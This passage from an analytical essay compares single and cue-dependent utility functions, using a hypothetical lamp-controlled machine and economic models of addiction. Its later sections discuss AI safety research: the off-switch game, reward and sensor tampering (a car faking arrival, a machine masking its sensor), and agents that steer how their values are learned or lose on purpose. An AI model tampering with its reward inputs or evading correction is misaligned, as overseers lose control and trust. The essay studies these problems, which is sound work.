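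Hypothetical answers can show whether a machine ignores red because it thinks red is impossible or because it values all red-lamp batches equally. If the engineer stipulates an even chance of red, the machine will start to prefer staples in the first case and remain indifferent in the second. In the second case, even hypothetical answers can't show how likely the machine thinks red is.

The answers also need some connection with choices, or the machine could be printing them at random. Karni and Schmeidler require the rankings of hypothetical lotteries to agree with ordinary preferences within each state. A U1 machine must therefore rank B above A when asked about a red lamp, as it does when it produces under one. A present-goal machine under a green lamp ranks A above B for a red day. This conflicts with what it makes when the lamp is red, but agrees with what it would put in the foreman's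 van this evening. Answers that conflict with later choices may therefore still be meaningful, and the engineer should compare them with choices made under the lamp that was lit when the machine answered.

Agreement within each colour does not test the offset between colours, because a machine could rank batches correctly under both and still invent its answer about which colour would have been better. To test that answer, we can give the machine an arm that changes the lamp, on a later day with the same batches and the same starting colour. If it said that a red lamp would have been better on the earlier day, it should now be willing to give something up to turn the lamp red. A refusal would be evidence against its answer, unless the machine objects to moving the arm or to changing the lamp as such.

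## Evidence from people whose wants change with a cue

An engineer can build a lamp machine to either design and then check its answers against its choices, but nobody knows a person's design in advance. Economists have modelled addiction both ways. Some give the addict a single utility function whose arguments include past use or cues, while others let a cue override the function the addict normally uses.

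### Past use inside one function

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argue that even strong addictions usually come from forward-looking choice with stable preferences. At each moment a person's utility is

u(y, c, S)

where c is consumption of the addictive good, y is consumption of everything else, and S is a stock built up by past use. The stock grows with use, and a fixed fraction of it wears off in each period. The person chooses a lifetime plan that maximises the discounted total of u within a budget. In Broome's notation, a comma comes before S, because the person has preferences about how large it is. If the good is harmful, a larger stock lowers utility, but it can also make the next unit more desirable.

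A two-day example with invented numbers shows how this works. A smoker has n cigarettes today and m tomorrow, and her utility after paying for them is

today: 12n − n²/2
tomorrow: (12 + n/2)m − m²/2 − 12n

Each cigarette a smoker has today adds half a point to the value of every cigarette she has tomorrow, and takes 12 points off tomorrow's total. If she smokes n cigarettes today, her best number tomorrow is 12 + n/2. Her best plan for both days is to smoke 8 today and 16 tomorrow. If she ignored tomorrow, she would smoke 12 today.

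If she hears that each cigarette will cost 3 points more tomorrow, she smokes 6 today and 12 tomorrow, while the smoker who ignores the future still smokes 12 today. Becker and Murphy treat this early response to an announced price rise as a major way to tell rational addiction from short-sighted habit. Expected stress has the opposite effect. If she expects a bad day tomorrow, when each cigarette will be worth 3 points more to her, she smokes 10 today and 20 tomorrow.

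The 12n term is a relative offset, so it affects only how much she smokes today, when she is choosing tomorrow's stock. Without it, she would smoke 24 today.

The theory defines a good as addictive for a person if using more of it now leads them to use more later. A larger stock of past use can make the good more desirable, but it can also make each further unit more damaging, so the added desire alone doesn't make the good addictive. The added desire is more likely to outweigh the added damage if the person discounts the future heavily or if the stock wears off fast.

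One unchanging function can therefore produce behaviour that looks like a change of goal. If the addiction is strong enough, a person who starts just below a certain level of past use drifts towards abstinence, and one who starts just above it drifts towards heavy use. A period of stress can raise someone's past use above that level and leave them addicted after the stress ends. According to Becker and Murphy, strong addictions also end abruptly, because each cut in use makes the next cut easier.

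### Cues inside one function

In *A Cue-Theory of Consumption*, Laibson (2001) models preferences that depend on external signals, or cues. Repeatedly pairing a cue with a good, such as a bar with cigarettes, eventually makes the good more desirable whenever the cue is present. Laibson's rational choice model predicts that people with these preferences will give something up to manage their cues, commit themselves in advance, and become briefly more impatient when a cue appears. The model derives a person's sensitivity to a cue from earlier pairings rather than assuming it.

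The following numbers are not Laibson's, but they show when one function of smoking and a cue would make someone avoid the cue.

| | Abstain | Smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Cue absent | 0 | −1 |
| Cue present | −6 | −3 |

This person smokes only when the cue is present. An evening with the cue is worth −3 and an evening without it is worth 0, so he would give up as much as 3 to avoid it. If we add 10 to both entries in the second row, he still smokes only when the cue is present, but now he seeks it out. Avoiding a cue is therefore evidence about its offset.

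He would not pay to rule out cigarettes while the cue is present, because that would reduce the evening's value from −3 to −6. A present-goal person, who judges the evening by the goal he has beforehand, would pay up to 1 either to avoid the cue or to make smoking impossible, as with the lock and the clamp in the lamp example.

A single function can still explain some commitments. Someone who empties the house of cigarettes removes both the option to smoke and the sight of the packet. If the sight is the cue, he is avoiding the cue rather than restricting what a later self can do. Evidence about commitment can distinguish the models only if the craving remains after the option has gone.

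### Cues that take over the decision

*Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) models a person with two modes. In the cold mode, he weighs consequences. A cue can trigger the hot mode, in which he uses the drug regardless of what he had intended. Before he knows whether this will happen, he chooses a way of life that exposes him to cues, one that avoids them, or rehabilitation. He also decides whether to use the drug if he stays in the cold mode.

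His addictive state s rises by one step after use and falls by one after abstinence, within fixed limits. Away from those limits, the value of being in state s is

V_s = max { u + σb + δ[(1 − σ)V_{s−1} + σV_{s+1}] }

Here u is the payoff from the way of life, b is the immediate benefit of using, and δ is the discount factor. The maximisation is over all possible plans, and σ is the chance of use under each plan. σ is 1 if he intends to use, the chance that a cue triggers the hot mode if he intends to abstain, and 0 if he is in rehabilitation.

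Suppose exposure is worth 10, avoidance 7 and rehabilitation 2. Using the substance gives an immediate benefit of 4 but reduces later value by 14, a net loss of 10. Three people intend to abstain and differ only in how easily cues lead them to use anyway.

| Chance of use if exposed | Chance if avoiding cues | Value of exposure | Value of avoidance | Value of rehabilitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
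| 20% | 10% | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 60% | 20% | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 90% | 70% | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The first lives normally, the second avoids cues, and the third enters a clinic. If the later harm were only 3, using the drug would bring a net gain of 1, and all three would deliberately expose themselves to cues and use it.

The equation contains one set of payoffs, so this is not quite a switching family, and the person need not have a separate goal in the hot mode. However, in the cold mode he plans exactly like a present-goal agent who expects a cue to give him a second goal of using the drug. The two descriptions differ in how he would regard his drug use during a craving. He would approve of it if his goal had switched, but might disapprove even while using the drug if his decision process had failed.

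In *From neuroscience to public policy*, Bernheim and Rangel (2005) describe a mechanism for such failures. A fast system in the brain learns which actions bring quick rewards in which conditions, and slower reasoning can override it. They argue that addictive substances act directly on the fast system, making its push towards use too strong. This is a mistaken forecast of reward, made during the craving. The person in the cold mode may still forecast his own behaviour perfectly, and the equation assumes that he does.

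The theories also predict different responses to warnings. In Becker and Murphy's model, someone who expects events to increase his future consumption becomes more addicted now. Bernheim and Rangel prove that if exposure becomes more likely to trigger the hot mode in every state, a person in the lowest state after first use never becomes more inclined to use, and may become less so. A heavy user may instead give up trying to abstain, because recovery would take him through states in which cues are now more likely to trigger the hot mode.

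### What addicts do

People respond to news about the future. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that new information about smoking had reduced cigarette consumption per person by 34 per cent by 1975, eleven years after the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third over the same period, although the main harm to them lay decades ahead. Becker and Murphy also cite research showing that small changes in liquor taxes had large effects on deaths from cirrhosis, which implies that either heavy drinkers cut down or fewer people became heavy drinkers.

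This is strong evidence against the view that most users ignore the future, but it only weakly supports a single utility function. A present-goal person with foresight would also respond to a health warning, and someone who fears the hot mode could do so by avoiding cues. Bernheim and Rangel themselves accept that users cut consumption before an expected price rise.

Both sides also cite veterans of the Vietnam War. Those addicted to heroin or opium at the end of the war relapsed much less than other young male addicts of the period. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that this was because they encountered fewer of the circumstances they associated with the drug once they were home. Becker and Murphy emphasise the veterans who did not recover or who turned to alcohol, as examples of how temporary stress can leave a lasting addiction. Coming home removed both the stress and the surroundings associated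 with the drug, so we cannot tell from this comparison which mattered.

Treatment programmes often advise recovering addicts to move away and avoid the places where they used drugs. This advice is consistent with every model except one that ignores cues. The decision to enter a locked clinic is more informative. Bernheim and Rangel report that people often do so because they expect cravings and want to control what they do during them, not to avoid the cravings. Others take disulfiram, which makes them ill if they drink alcohol. An agent with a single utility function of consumption and cue would not choose either constraint unless it also eased the craving.

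Even this evidence is limited, because a locked clinic provides company and medical care, and knowing that a drink is out of reach may weaken the desire for it. Gul and Pesendorfer's self-control model also explains why someone would pay to remove a temptation, without assuming that their goal changes. Disulfiram is a better example than methadone, which some heroin users take as a substitute, because methadone produces a mild high and so changes the user's state as well as the value of using heroin.

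Some addicts describe their drug use as a mistake while it is happening. Bernheim and Rangel reproduce an account of a man who rushed out to find heroin although he knew at the time that it would be disastrous. If the craving had simply switched him to a different utility function, he would have approved of the search until the craving passed. His disapproval fits a failed decision process better, though a report like this is weaker evidence than a choice. Offering to take him to a clinic at that moment would test whether he would act on his disapproval.

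Figures on quitting are harder to interpret. In 2000, 70 per cent of current US smokers said they wanted to stop completely, and 41 per cent had stopped for at least a day in an attempt to quit, but only 4.7 per cent abstained for more than three months. Withdrawal is worst at the start, so many relapsed after enduring most of the discomfort. They may have misjudged their later cravings. But a smoker who knew her chances were poor could still think the attempt worthwhile, just as someone can buy a lottery ticket knowing the odds.

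### Choosing now for a later appetite

A person who chooses by today's appetite may be following the present-goal rule, or may wrongly expect that appetite to last. Economists call this mistake *projection bias*. The cue-blind rule is its extreme form, in which the person expects no change at all.

Suppose an office worker orders a snack for next week, either fruit or a chocolate bar. When she is hungry, the bar is worth 6 more to her than the fruit, and when she is full, it is worth 4 less. She may be hungry or full when she orders, and the delivery may come just after lunch or late in the afternoon. The table gives the bar's advantage as she calculates it when ordering. In the last column, her estimate moves only 30 per cent of the way from the bar's advantage when she orders to its advantage when it arrives.

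| When ordering | At delivery | Extended function | Present-goal rule | Partial forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Full | Hungry | 6 | −4 | −1 |
| Hungry | Full | −4 | 6 | 3 |
| Hungry | Hungry | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The middle rows distinguish the extended function from the other two. The remaining two columns always have the same sign, so they predict the same orders. Changing the snacks would distinguish a partial forecast from the pure present-goal rule, because with a partial forecast she would order a bar on a full stomach if its advantage under hunger were large enough. But advance orders alone cannot distinguish the partial forecast from Pettigrew's rule with a weight of 0.3 on the later self, whatever the snacks. Someone who foresees the later want and gives it a weight of 0.3 calculates 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × (−4) = −1, the same as someone who underestimates it.

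A worker who is hungry at four o'clock today may reasonably expect to be hungry at four o'clock next week. An experimenter should therefore give sandwiches to a random half of the workers before they order, and tell everyone that chance decided who got one. If the sandwiches still affect orders for next week, that effect is hard to explain as a sensible inference about next week's hunger.

### Separating foresight from misprediction

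Next, the experimenter can let the worker swap her snack on delivery and ask her beforehand which snack she will take. Suppose she is full and orders fruit for a hungry afternoon. A mistaken forecaster predicts that she will keep the fruit. A present-goal person predicts that she will take the bar, but orders the fruit anyway in case she can't swap. A prize for accuracy encourages honest predictions, but it must be small, since a large one would give her a reason to stick to her prediction.

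Then the experimenter offers to make the order binding. Using the values in the table, the present-goal worker would pay up to 4 to stop herself from swapping the fruit for the bar. The mistaken forecaster expects no swap, so she would pay nothing. Someone who foresees the later want but gives it a weight of 0.3 would pay up to 1. The worker with an extended function orders the bar and has no reason to make the order binding.

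Experimenters should make the same offer to hungry workers who are ordering for a time when they will be full. The present-goal rule predicts that these workers will pay up to 6 to stop themselves from swapping the *bar* for fruit. This applies the two-way resistance test to snacks. If people pay to bind themselves to fruit but never to chocolate, they probably have a settled preference for healthy food and fear a lapse. That would be closer to Bernheim and Rangel's account than to a model with two equal goals.

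Similar problems arise when a smoker who wants to quit can deposit her own money and lose it if a test six months later shows nicotine. While calm, she values abstaining at $100 more than smoking. While craving, she values smoking at $30 more than abstaining. If she foresees this, she signs for a $50 deposit because it will stop her from smoking, and refuses a $20 one because it won't. If she wrongly expects to value smoking at only $10 more while craving, she signs for the $20 deposit, smokes, and loses the money. If she expects no craving, she sees no reason to sign.

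A smoker who refuses every deposit may therefore be badly mistaken about her cravings, or may have an extended function and be content to smoke when she craves. The take-up rate alone cannot show how many smokers belong to each group. A smoker can also lose a deposit without having made a mistake. Suppose the craving will be worth $30 with a probability of 60 per cent and $70 otherwise. By her calm values a $50 deposit is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = $40 to her, so she should sign despite a 40 per cent chance of losing the money. To detect mistakes, the experimenter has to ask each signer to estimate her chance of success and compare the average estimate with the proportion who pass.

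Another test is to show the office worker a record of her orders and swaps after several weeks. A mistaken forecaster who trusts the record should start ordering the bar for hungry afternoons. A present-goal worker learns nothing new from it, so she keeps ordering fruit and paying for the lock.

### Hunger compared with a lamp

Hunger, craving and stress are internal, whereas a lamp or a bar is external. The economic models do not depend on this difference. Becker and Murphy's stock is internal, Laibson's cues are external but act through a learned sensitivity, and Bernheim and Rangel include both surroundings and bodily states among the inputs to a decision. The proof for a known and fixed cue also applies to hunger if the person knows how hungry she is and none of the options changes her hunger before the outcome arrives.

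A snack breaks the second condition, because eating it removes the hunger. The goal route and the outcome route are also harder to separate when the signal is an internal state than when it is a lamp. Missing lunch makes a person hungry, which makes her want food more and also makes food benefit her more. If a worker who is full orders a bar for an afternoon when she will be hungry, she may be giving weight to a later goal, or she may have one lasting goal of feeling well and know that the bar will do more for it then. For this reason, hunger can favour an extended function more readily than an arbitrary signal would.

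Internal states are also harder to observe and remember than external signals. Anyone can check a lamp, but an experimenter has to infer a craving from reports or the time since the last dose, and a calm person has to recall what a craving was like. Misprediction is therefore a more likely explanation for choices about hunger or drugs than for choices about a visible signal with a published timetable. An experiment that gave people different tasks to value under a green and a red light would avoid much of this difficulty, but the participants might treat the colours as instructions and never acquire the wants the experiment was meant to study.

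## Whether any other test could tell the models apart

The experiments with snacks and deposits used the same kinds of test as the factory: choices made in advance, offers to control a cue, and questions about what someone would do or prefer. Failing to think of another kind of test does not prove that none exists, so the claim that the models can disagree *only* under uncertainty, influence or counterfactual questioning needs an argument. The agreement result provides most of that argument.

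### The argument for "only"

If the two models predict different choices or answers in some situation, at least one of the three premises of the agreement result must be false. This holds if both models describe ideal maximisers with the same options and probabilities, and each column of the extended function is a positive affine transformation of the matching member of the family.

If the known-cue premise is false, the agent is uncertain about the cue, and if the fixed-cue premise is false, the agent can influence the cue. If only the same-column premise is false, the agent knows the cue and cannot change it, but still compares outcomes under different cue values. The inspector's question about yesterday and the choice about the spare spool of wire are both examples of this last case. The spool choice isn't counterfactual, because both days really happen, so the third item on the list should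 be "comparison across cues", which includes counterfactual questions.

With that change the list is complete, but it can be reduced to one condition. The two models can predict different behaviour only if the agent compares outcomes under different cue values. A machine that is uncertain about the lamp's colour does this because its options have possible outcomes under both colours. A machine that can reach the switch does it because it compares a future in which the lamp is green with one in which it is red.

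The argument is valid, so a counterexample has to violate one of its assumptions. The first is that the agent makes no mistakes and never runs out of time or memory. The second is that both models treat the same physical fact as the cue. The third is a particular list of outcomes, in which a world *w* includes the goods the machine produces but not the batches it declined or the text of its program.

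Everitt and colleagues found a similar dependence on labels in a grid world where some tiles set the agent's rewards for rocks and diamonds. Stepping on those tiles counts as tampering with a reward function, rather than as ordinary movement, only because the designers interpret the tiles as a reward function.

### A forged or misread lamp

Suppose the machine's sensor is unreliable. It reads green this morning, and the machine assigns an 80 per cent probability to the lamp being green. If the machine has a switching family, the sensor's reading selects the goal, so the machine counts clips and makes A. An extended function instead takes the lamp's actual colour as its argument. Under U1, A is then worth 8, C 5.4 and B 0.8, so a machine with this function also makes A.

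A worker now offers to climb up and look at the lamp, for a fee in clips from the machine's stock.

| Machine | Expected utility without the check | With a free check | Highest fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| U1, lamp as argument | 8 | 8.8 | 1 clip |
| U2, lamp as argument | 8 | 12 | 5 clips |
| U3, lamp as argument | 9.2 | 10 | 1 clip |
| Switching on the reading, present-goal rule | 10 | 10 | Nothing |

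After the check, a U1 machine makes A if the lamp is green and B if it is red, which is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. The check gains it 0.8, so it would sacrifice up to 1 clip for the check, because a clip adds to its utility only in the 80 per cent of cases where the lamp is green. The switching machine expects 10 clips with or without the check. If the worker would also correct the sensor, the switching machine would sacrifice up to 2 clips to keep him off the ladder, since there is a 20 per cent chance that the correction would turn it into a staple-maker.

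Whether this is uncertainty about the cue depends on which fact we call the cue. The extended function's cue is the lamp's colour, which the machine is unsure about, while the family's cue is the reading, which it knows. The two machines differ because their designers chose different cues, not because of the number of functions. If the extended function took the reading as its argument, the machine would pay nothing for the check. If the family's cue were the lamp's colour, and the machine judged each possibility by the function for the lamp's colour in that possibility, it would pay the same fee as a machine with an extended function of the same scale and offset. Forgery therefore adds no new exception to the list, although it shows which fact a machine's goal depends on.

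The machine might also forge the signal. Everitt and colleagues use the term "RF-input tampering" for cases where an agent corrupts the information that reaches its reward function (RF) but leaves the function alone. In one hypothetical example, a self-driving car finds a bug that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving. The lamp machine could put a green filter over its sensor while the lamp is red. If U1 takes the reading as its argument, the machine fits the filter and gets 10 instead of 4. If U1 takes the lamp, the filter is useless, and the machine reaches for the lamp's switch instead.

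### A cue that is evidence about one goal

The lamp could also give information about something else. Suppose the factory receives an order each day for either clips or staples, and the foreman sets the lamp to tell the machine which. The machine's only aim is to fill the order, so its utility is the number of clips on a clip day and the number of staples on a staple day, whatever colour the lamp is.

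In this third model, the lamp does not select the goal, and the machine does not care about the lamp's colour for its own sake. We can still write the goal as a single function of the goods and the order. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the standard way to do this, the Harsanyi transformation. The transformation replaces an agent's uncertainty about the utilities with a chance event, in which "Nature" picks them according to known probabilities.

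When the lamp is reliable, all three models predict A under green and B under red. To see where the third differs, suppose that clip and staple orders are equally likely and that the lamp is right 90 per cent of the time. Under this model, the machine's best batch without the lamp is A, worth 5. With the lamp, it expects 9 from making A on a green morning and 3.6 from making B on a red one, an average of 6.3, so the lamp is worth 1.3 to it. If the machine sets the lamp to green before the foreman arrives, it learns nothing about the order and its expected utility falls to 5. A U1 machine gains by setting the lamp to green, because its expected utility rises from 7, when green and red are equally likely, to 10.

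A telephone call separates the third model from the other two more directly. The lamp is green, the machine can see this, and nobody can change it. The foreman then rings to say that he set the lamp wrongly and the order is for staples. The machine that wants to fill the order makes B, while the switching machine and the U1 machine both make A. This test works with a known and fixed cue, but it doesn't contradict the agreement result, because it doesn't separate the switching family from the extended function.

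*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the third model to a robot that a person can switch off. The robot wants whatever the person wants, but it is unsure whether its planned action is good for her. Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person blocks the action exactly when it is harmful, waiting for her decision has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. So the robot has a reason to leave the switch working and no reason to press it. The proof resembles the proof that free information never lowers a decision-maker's expected utility.

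The result depends on how good the signal is. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, so the robot stops deferring when *e* exceeds 40 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, if the person is boundedly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

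An assistant may do better not to wait for a person's answer, even if the person is rational. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a user wants to delete some files and knows which version of the operating system is running. The assistant doesn't know this, but it knows which version the deletion code works with. The user's answer can't take account of what only the assistant has seen, and in the best joint plan the assistant sometimes acts without asking.

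Uncertainty about a goal affects behaviour only when the agent can learn more about that goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent with no way to learn about its reward function behaves exactly as if that function were the average of all the possible ones. Without a lamp or a telephone, the order-filling machine acts like one that has always valued clips and staples at half a point each.

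*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows what happens when a designer mixes this model with the present-goal rule. An agent is evenly split on whether it should value cakes or deaths, and can produce either one cake or three deaths. It can first ask its programmer which value is right. If it judges the results by its present, divided values, asking is worth ½ × ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ × 3 = 1. Not asking is worth ½ × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If it treats the answer as evidence, it judges each result by the value that the answer supports. Asking is then worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2, so it asks.

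An agent that judges by its later values can still have a reason to avoid asking about them. Suppose it can predict that the programmer will answer "cake", but it remains evenly split until it hears the answer. Asking is then worth 1 and not asking is still worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. Armstrong's remedy is to require that the agent's present probability for each set of values equal the average probability it expects to have later, whatever it does, and that this also hold given any other fact. An agent that foresees the answer "cake" would then already value cakes.

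It can be hard to tell revealing a goal from fixing one. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) imagine a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking would earn a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one reveals a fact that the child cannot affect. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of parent determines the career, so the child asks the mother to get the higher reward.

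The chess example shows that an agent can exploit a cue without changing its odds. A coin toss decides which side the agent plays, and the agent normally earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns the point if its side loses. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning. The swap influences the cue because it changes the cue's value on every toss, but a test that checks only how often each value occurs overall would not detect this influence.

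One message can also carry both kinds of signal. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models a person who sends a robot her preferences together with a separate shutdown command. The robot learns about its task from the preferences, while the command works as an emergency stop whose utility does not depend on the task.

### New colours and limited machines

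Suppose the lamp glows a reddish orange. The formula for U1 includes a number *r*, which is 0 for green and 1 for red. If the machine reads this shade as 0.7, U1 gives A a value of 3, B 2.8 and C 3.9, so the machine makes C. A machine with a family of only two functions, one for green and one for red, has none for orange. If its designer told it to use the function for the nearest colour, it makes B.

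An unseen cue does not distinguish one utility function from several. The machines behave differently under the orange lamp, although its colour is known and fixed, because their designers extended the original rules differently. The designers could have made the opposite choices. A family can have one member for every shade, each weighing clips and staples by *r*, and an extended function can treat every shade above 0.5 as red. Once both models cover orange, the agreement result applies to the orange column too. The test therefore shows how a designer, or a training process, extended a rule beyond the cases it covered, which can matter a great deal in practice.

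Limits on memory can hide a real difference between the models. Suppose a designer writes U1 into a machine that can hold only one column of numbers at a time. When asked to fill the van before the foreman tosses his coin, the machine uses whichever column is loaded, so it behaves as if it followed the present-goal rule. If the designer adds memory, it begins to respond to the odds, which a true present-goal machine never does. Designers also have reasons to save computation. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent can be simpler if it ignores future changes to its reward function, because it need not forecast how they will affect its later behaviour. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues, consistently maximising expected utility is intractable, so every real machine is limited to some degree.

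Mistakes create a more serious problem for the claim. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs more often when less is at stake. Suppose a lamp machine errs in the same way, and picks the better of two batches with probability

1/(1 + e^(−d))

where *d* is the difference in utility between them. On a red morning with only B and C available, *d* is 1 under U1 and 5 under U2. The U1 machine makes B on about 73 per cent of such mornings, and the U2 machine on more than 99 per cent. The lamp's colour is known and fixed, and every comparison stays in the red column. Even so, the error rates reveal the relative scale, provided the machine is equally careful under both colours.

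Because of that proviso, the test can't show how many utility functions the agent has. A switching family that is more careful under red than under green would make the same mistakes as U2, just as a change in odds can have the same effect on bets as a change in scale. The relative offset also remains hidden, because it cancels in *d*. But the result that U1, U2 and U3 agree on ordinary mornings applies only to agents that never err. For agents that do, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) offers a possible method. It constructs models of behaviour at every level of competence for a given utility function, so an observer could compare how well U1 and U2 predict the same record of mistakes.

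### Reading the program

An engineer who finds two scoring routines or one formula inside the machine learns about its implementation, not its behaviour. But inspection can still change what happens to the machine. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes CliqueBot, a program that cooperates with another program only if their source code is identical. It does not cooperate with a program that behaves identically but is formatted differently. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, so it responds to the other program's behaviour rather than the way its code is written.

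A supplier might give extra wire to any machine whose program has just one scoring routine. The two designs would then face different options, so the agreement result would no longer apply. Everitt and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that a reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Without that assumption, an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. If the lamp machine can rewrite its program to please the supplier, its decision whether to do so is ordinary behaviour, and an observer must include the supplier's reaction among the consequences. If it can't, the supplier is testing the machine's implementation rather than its behaviour.

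### One function for any behaviour

A critic could object that a single function can fit any behaviour if we describe outcomes in enough detail. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) retells an example by Amartya Sen in which a guest chooses between two pieces of fruit and leaves the other for the host. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple over the big one. These preferences are circular, but they stop being circular if we count "taking the big apple and leaving the host the small one" as a different outcome from "taking the big apple and leaving the orange".

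Broome asked how far this splitting of outcomes could go. His character Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. We can remove this circle too, by counting "home when Rome was on offer" and "home when mountaineering was on offer" as different outcomes. But if we may always split outcomes like this, the requirement that preferences be transitive rules out nothing.

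At its extreme, the method assigns a utility of 1 to every history in which an agent does what it actually does, and 0 to every other history. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that expected utility trivially describes any behaviour when applied to histories of actions. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that of an agent that does nothing. Everitt and colleagues use the same construction to design a reward. In one of their grids, the agent receives it only if it steps up, steps right and then stops. They add that such a reward would have no practical use, since programming the behaviour directly would usually be easier.

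The objection applies to two-way resistance. A single function can give 1 to histories in which the machine pays to keep a green lamp green and a red lamp red. It can even give 1 to histories in which the machine buys the lock on Monday and the key on Tuesday. The argument that no extended function predicts both purchases relies on the assumption that paying a fee never improves an outcome, but under this function it does.

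The claim has content only if we restrict what counts as an outcome before the test. For the lamp machine, an outcome can include the goods and the lamp's colour on the day that counts. It cannot include the colour at the time of choosing, the options the machine declined, or its own earlier choices. In the test for steering, the machine can pay for green, for red or for neither under each present colour, so there are nine possible patterns. Some extended function fits each of the nine if outcomes are unrestricted, but the restriction leaves only the three in which the machine does the same thing under both colours.

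Philosophers disagree about how to justify such restrictions for people. Broome suggested counting two outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, we could allow every split but require indifference between two outcomes when there is no rational ground for preferring one. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* argues that the main proposals are either too permissive or unjustified, and suggests accepting that the requirements of rationality are not universal.

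To compare the two models, we only need to fix in advance what each may appeal to, which takes less than a theory of rational preference. We can relax this restriction when an added feature predicts something new. According to Mamou, the philosopher James Dreier would accept Maurice's split if Maurice also had a suitable preference between "home when Rome was on offer" and mountaineering. Mamou replies that someone else could have the same circular preferences for equally good reasons and fail this check, but allows that such preferences are sometimes evidence. Evidence of this kind is enough for comparing models of a machine. If someone explains two-way resistance as a dislike of changing the lamp, the dislike should have a size, and a large enough offer of clips should overcome it. The function that gives 1 to whatever the machine does makes no such prediction, because nobody can write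 it down until they know what the machine does.

### Whether the tests count functions

The opposite objection is that none of these tests bears on the number of utility functions. A set of functions selected by a cue does not, without further assumptions, predict how behaviour under one cue relates to behaviour under another. Each test therefore had to add a rule connecting the functions, and the prediction it tested came from that rule.

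This objection is correct, and we can take it further. We can write the present-goal machine's values as one formula, V(w, colour now), which counts clips if the lamp is green now and staples if it is red. We can also write U1 as two functions, one for each colour, with an exchange rate of one clip to one staple and an offset of zero. Neither rewriting changes how the machine behaves, so we can't tell from behaviour how many functions a machine has.

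The tests detect whether the agent's ranking of complete outcomes stays the same when the cue changes. A U1 machine's ranking stays the same, while a present-goal machine's changes. Observation can therefore show whether an agent has one utility function or several if "one utility function" means one lasting ranking, but not if it means one formula.

The original claim is wrong as worded, because the spool separates the models without involving uncertainty, influence or a counterfactual question. Replacing "counterfactual question" with "comparison across cues" repairs the claim for ideal agents, as long as both models use the same cue and the same restricted list of outcomes. The repair does not work for agents that make mistakes, because their error rates can reveal a relative scale on an ordinary red morning. The repaired claim is also about whether rankings last or change, so someone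 who finds two-way resistance learns that the machine's ranking changes with the lamp, but not how many functions its designer wrote.
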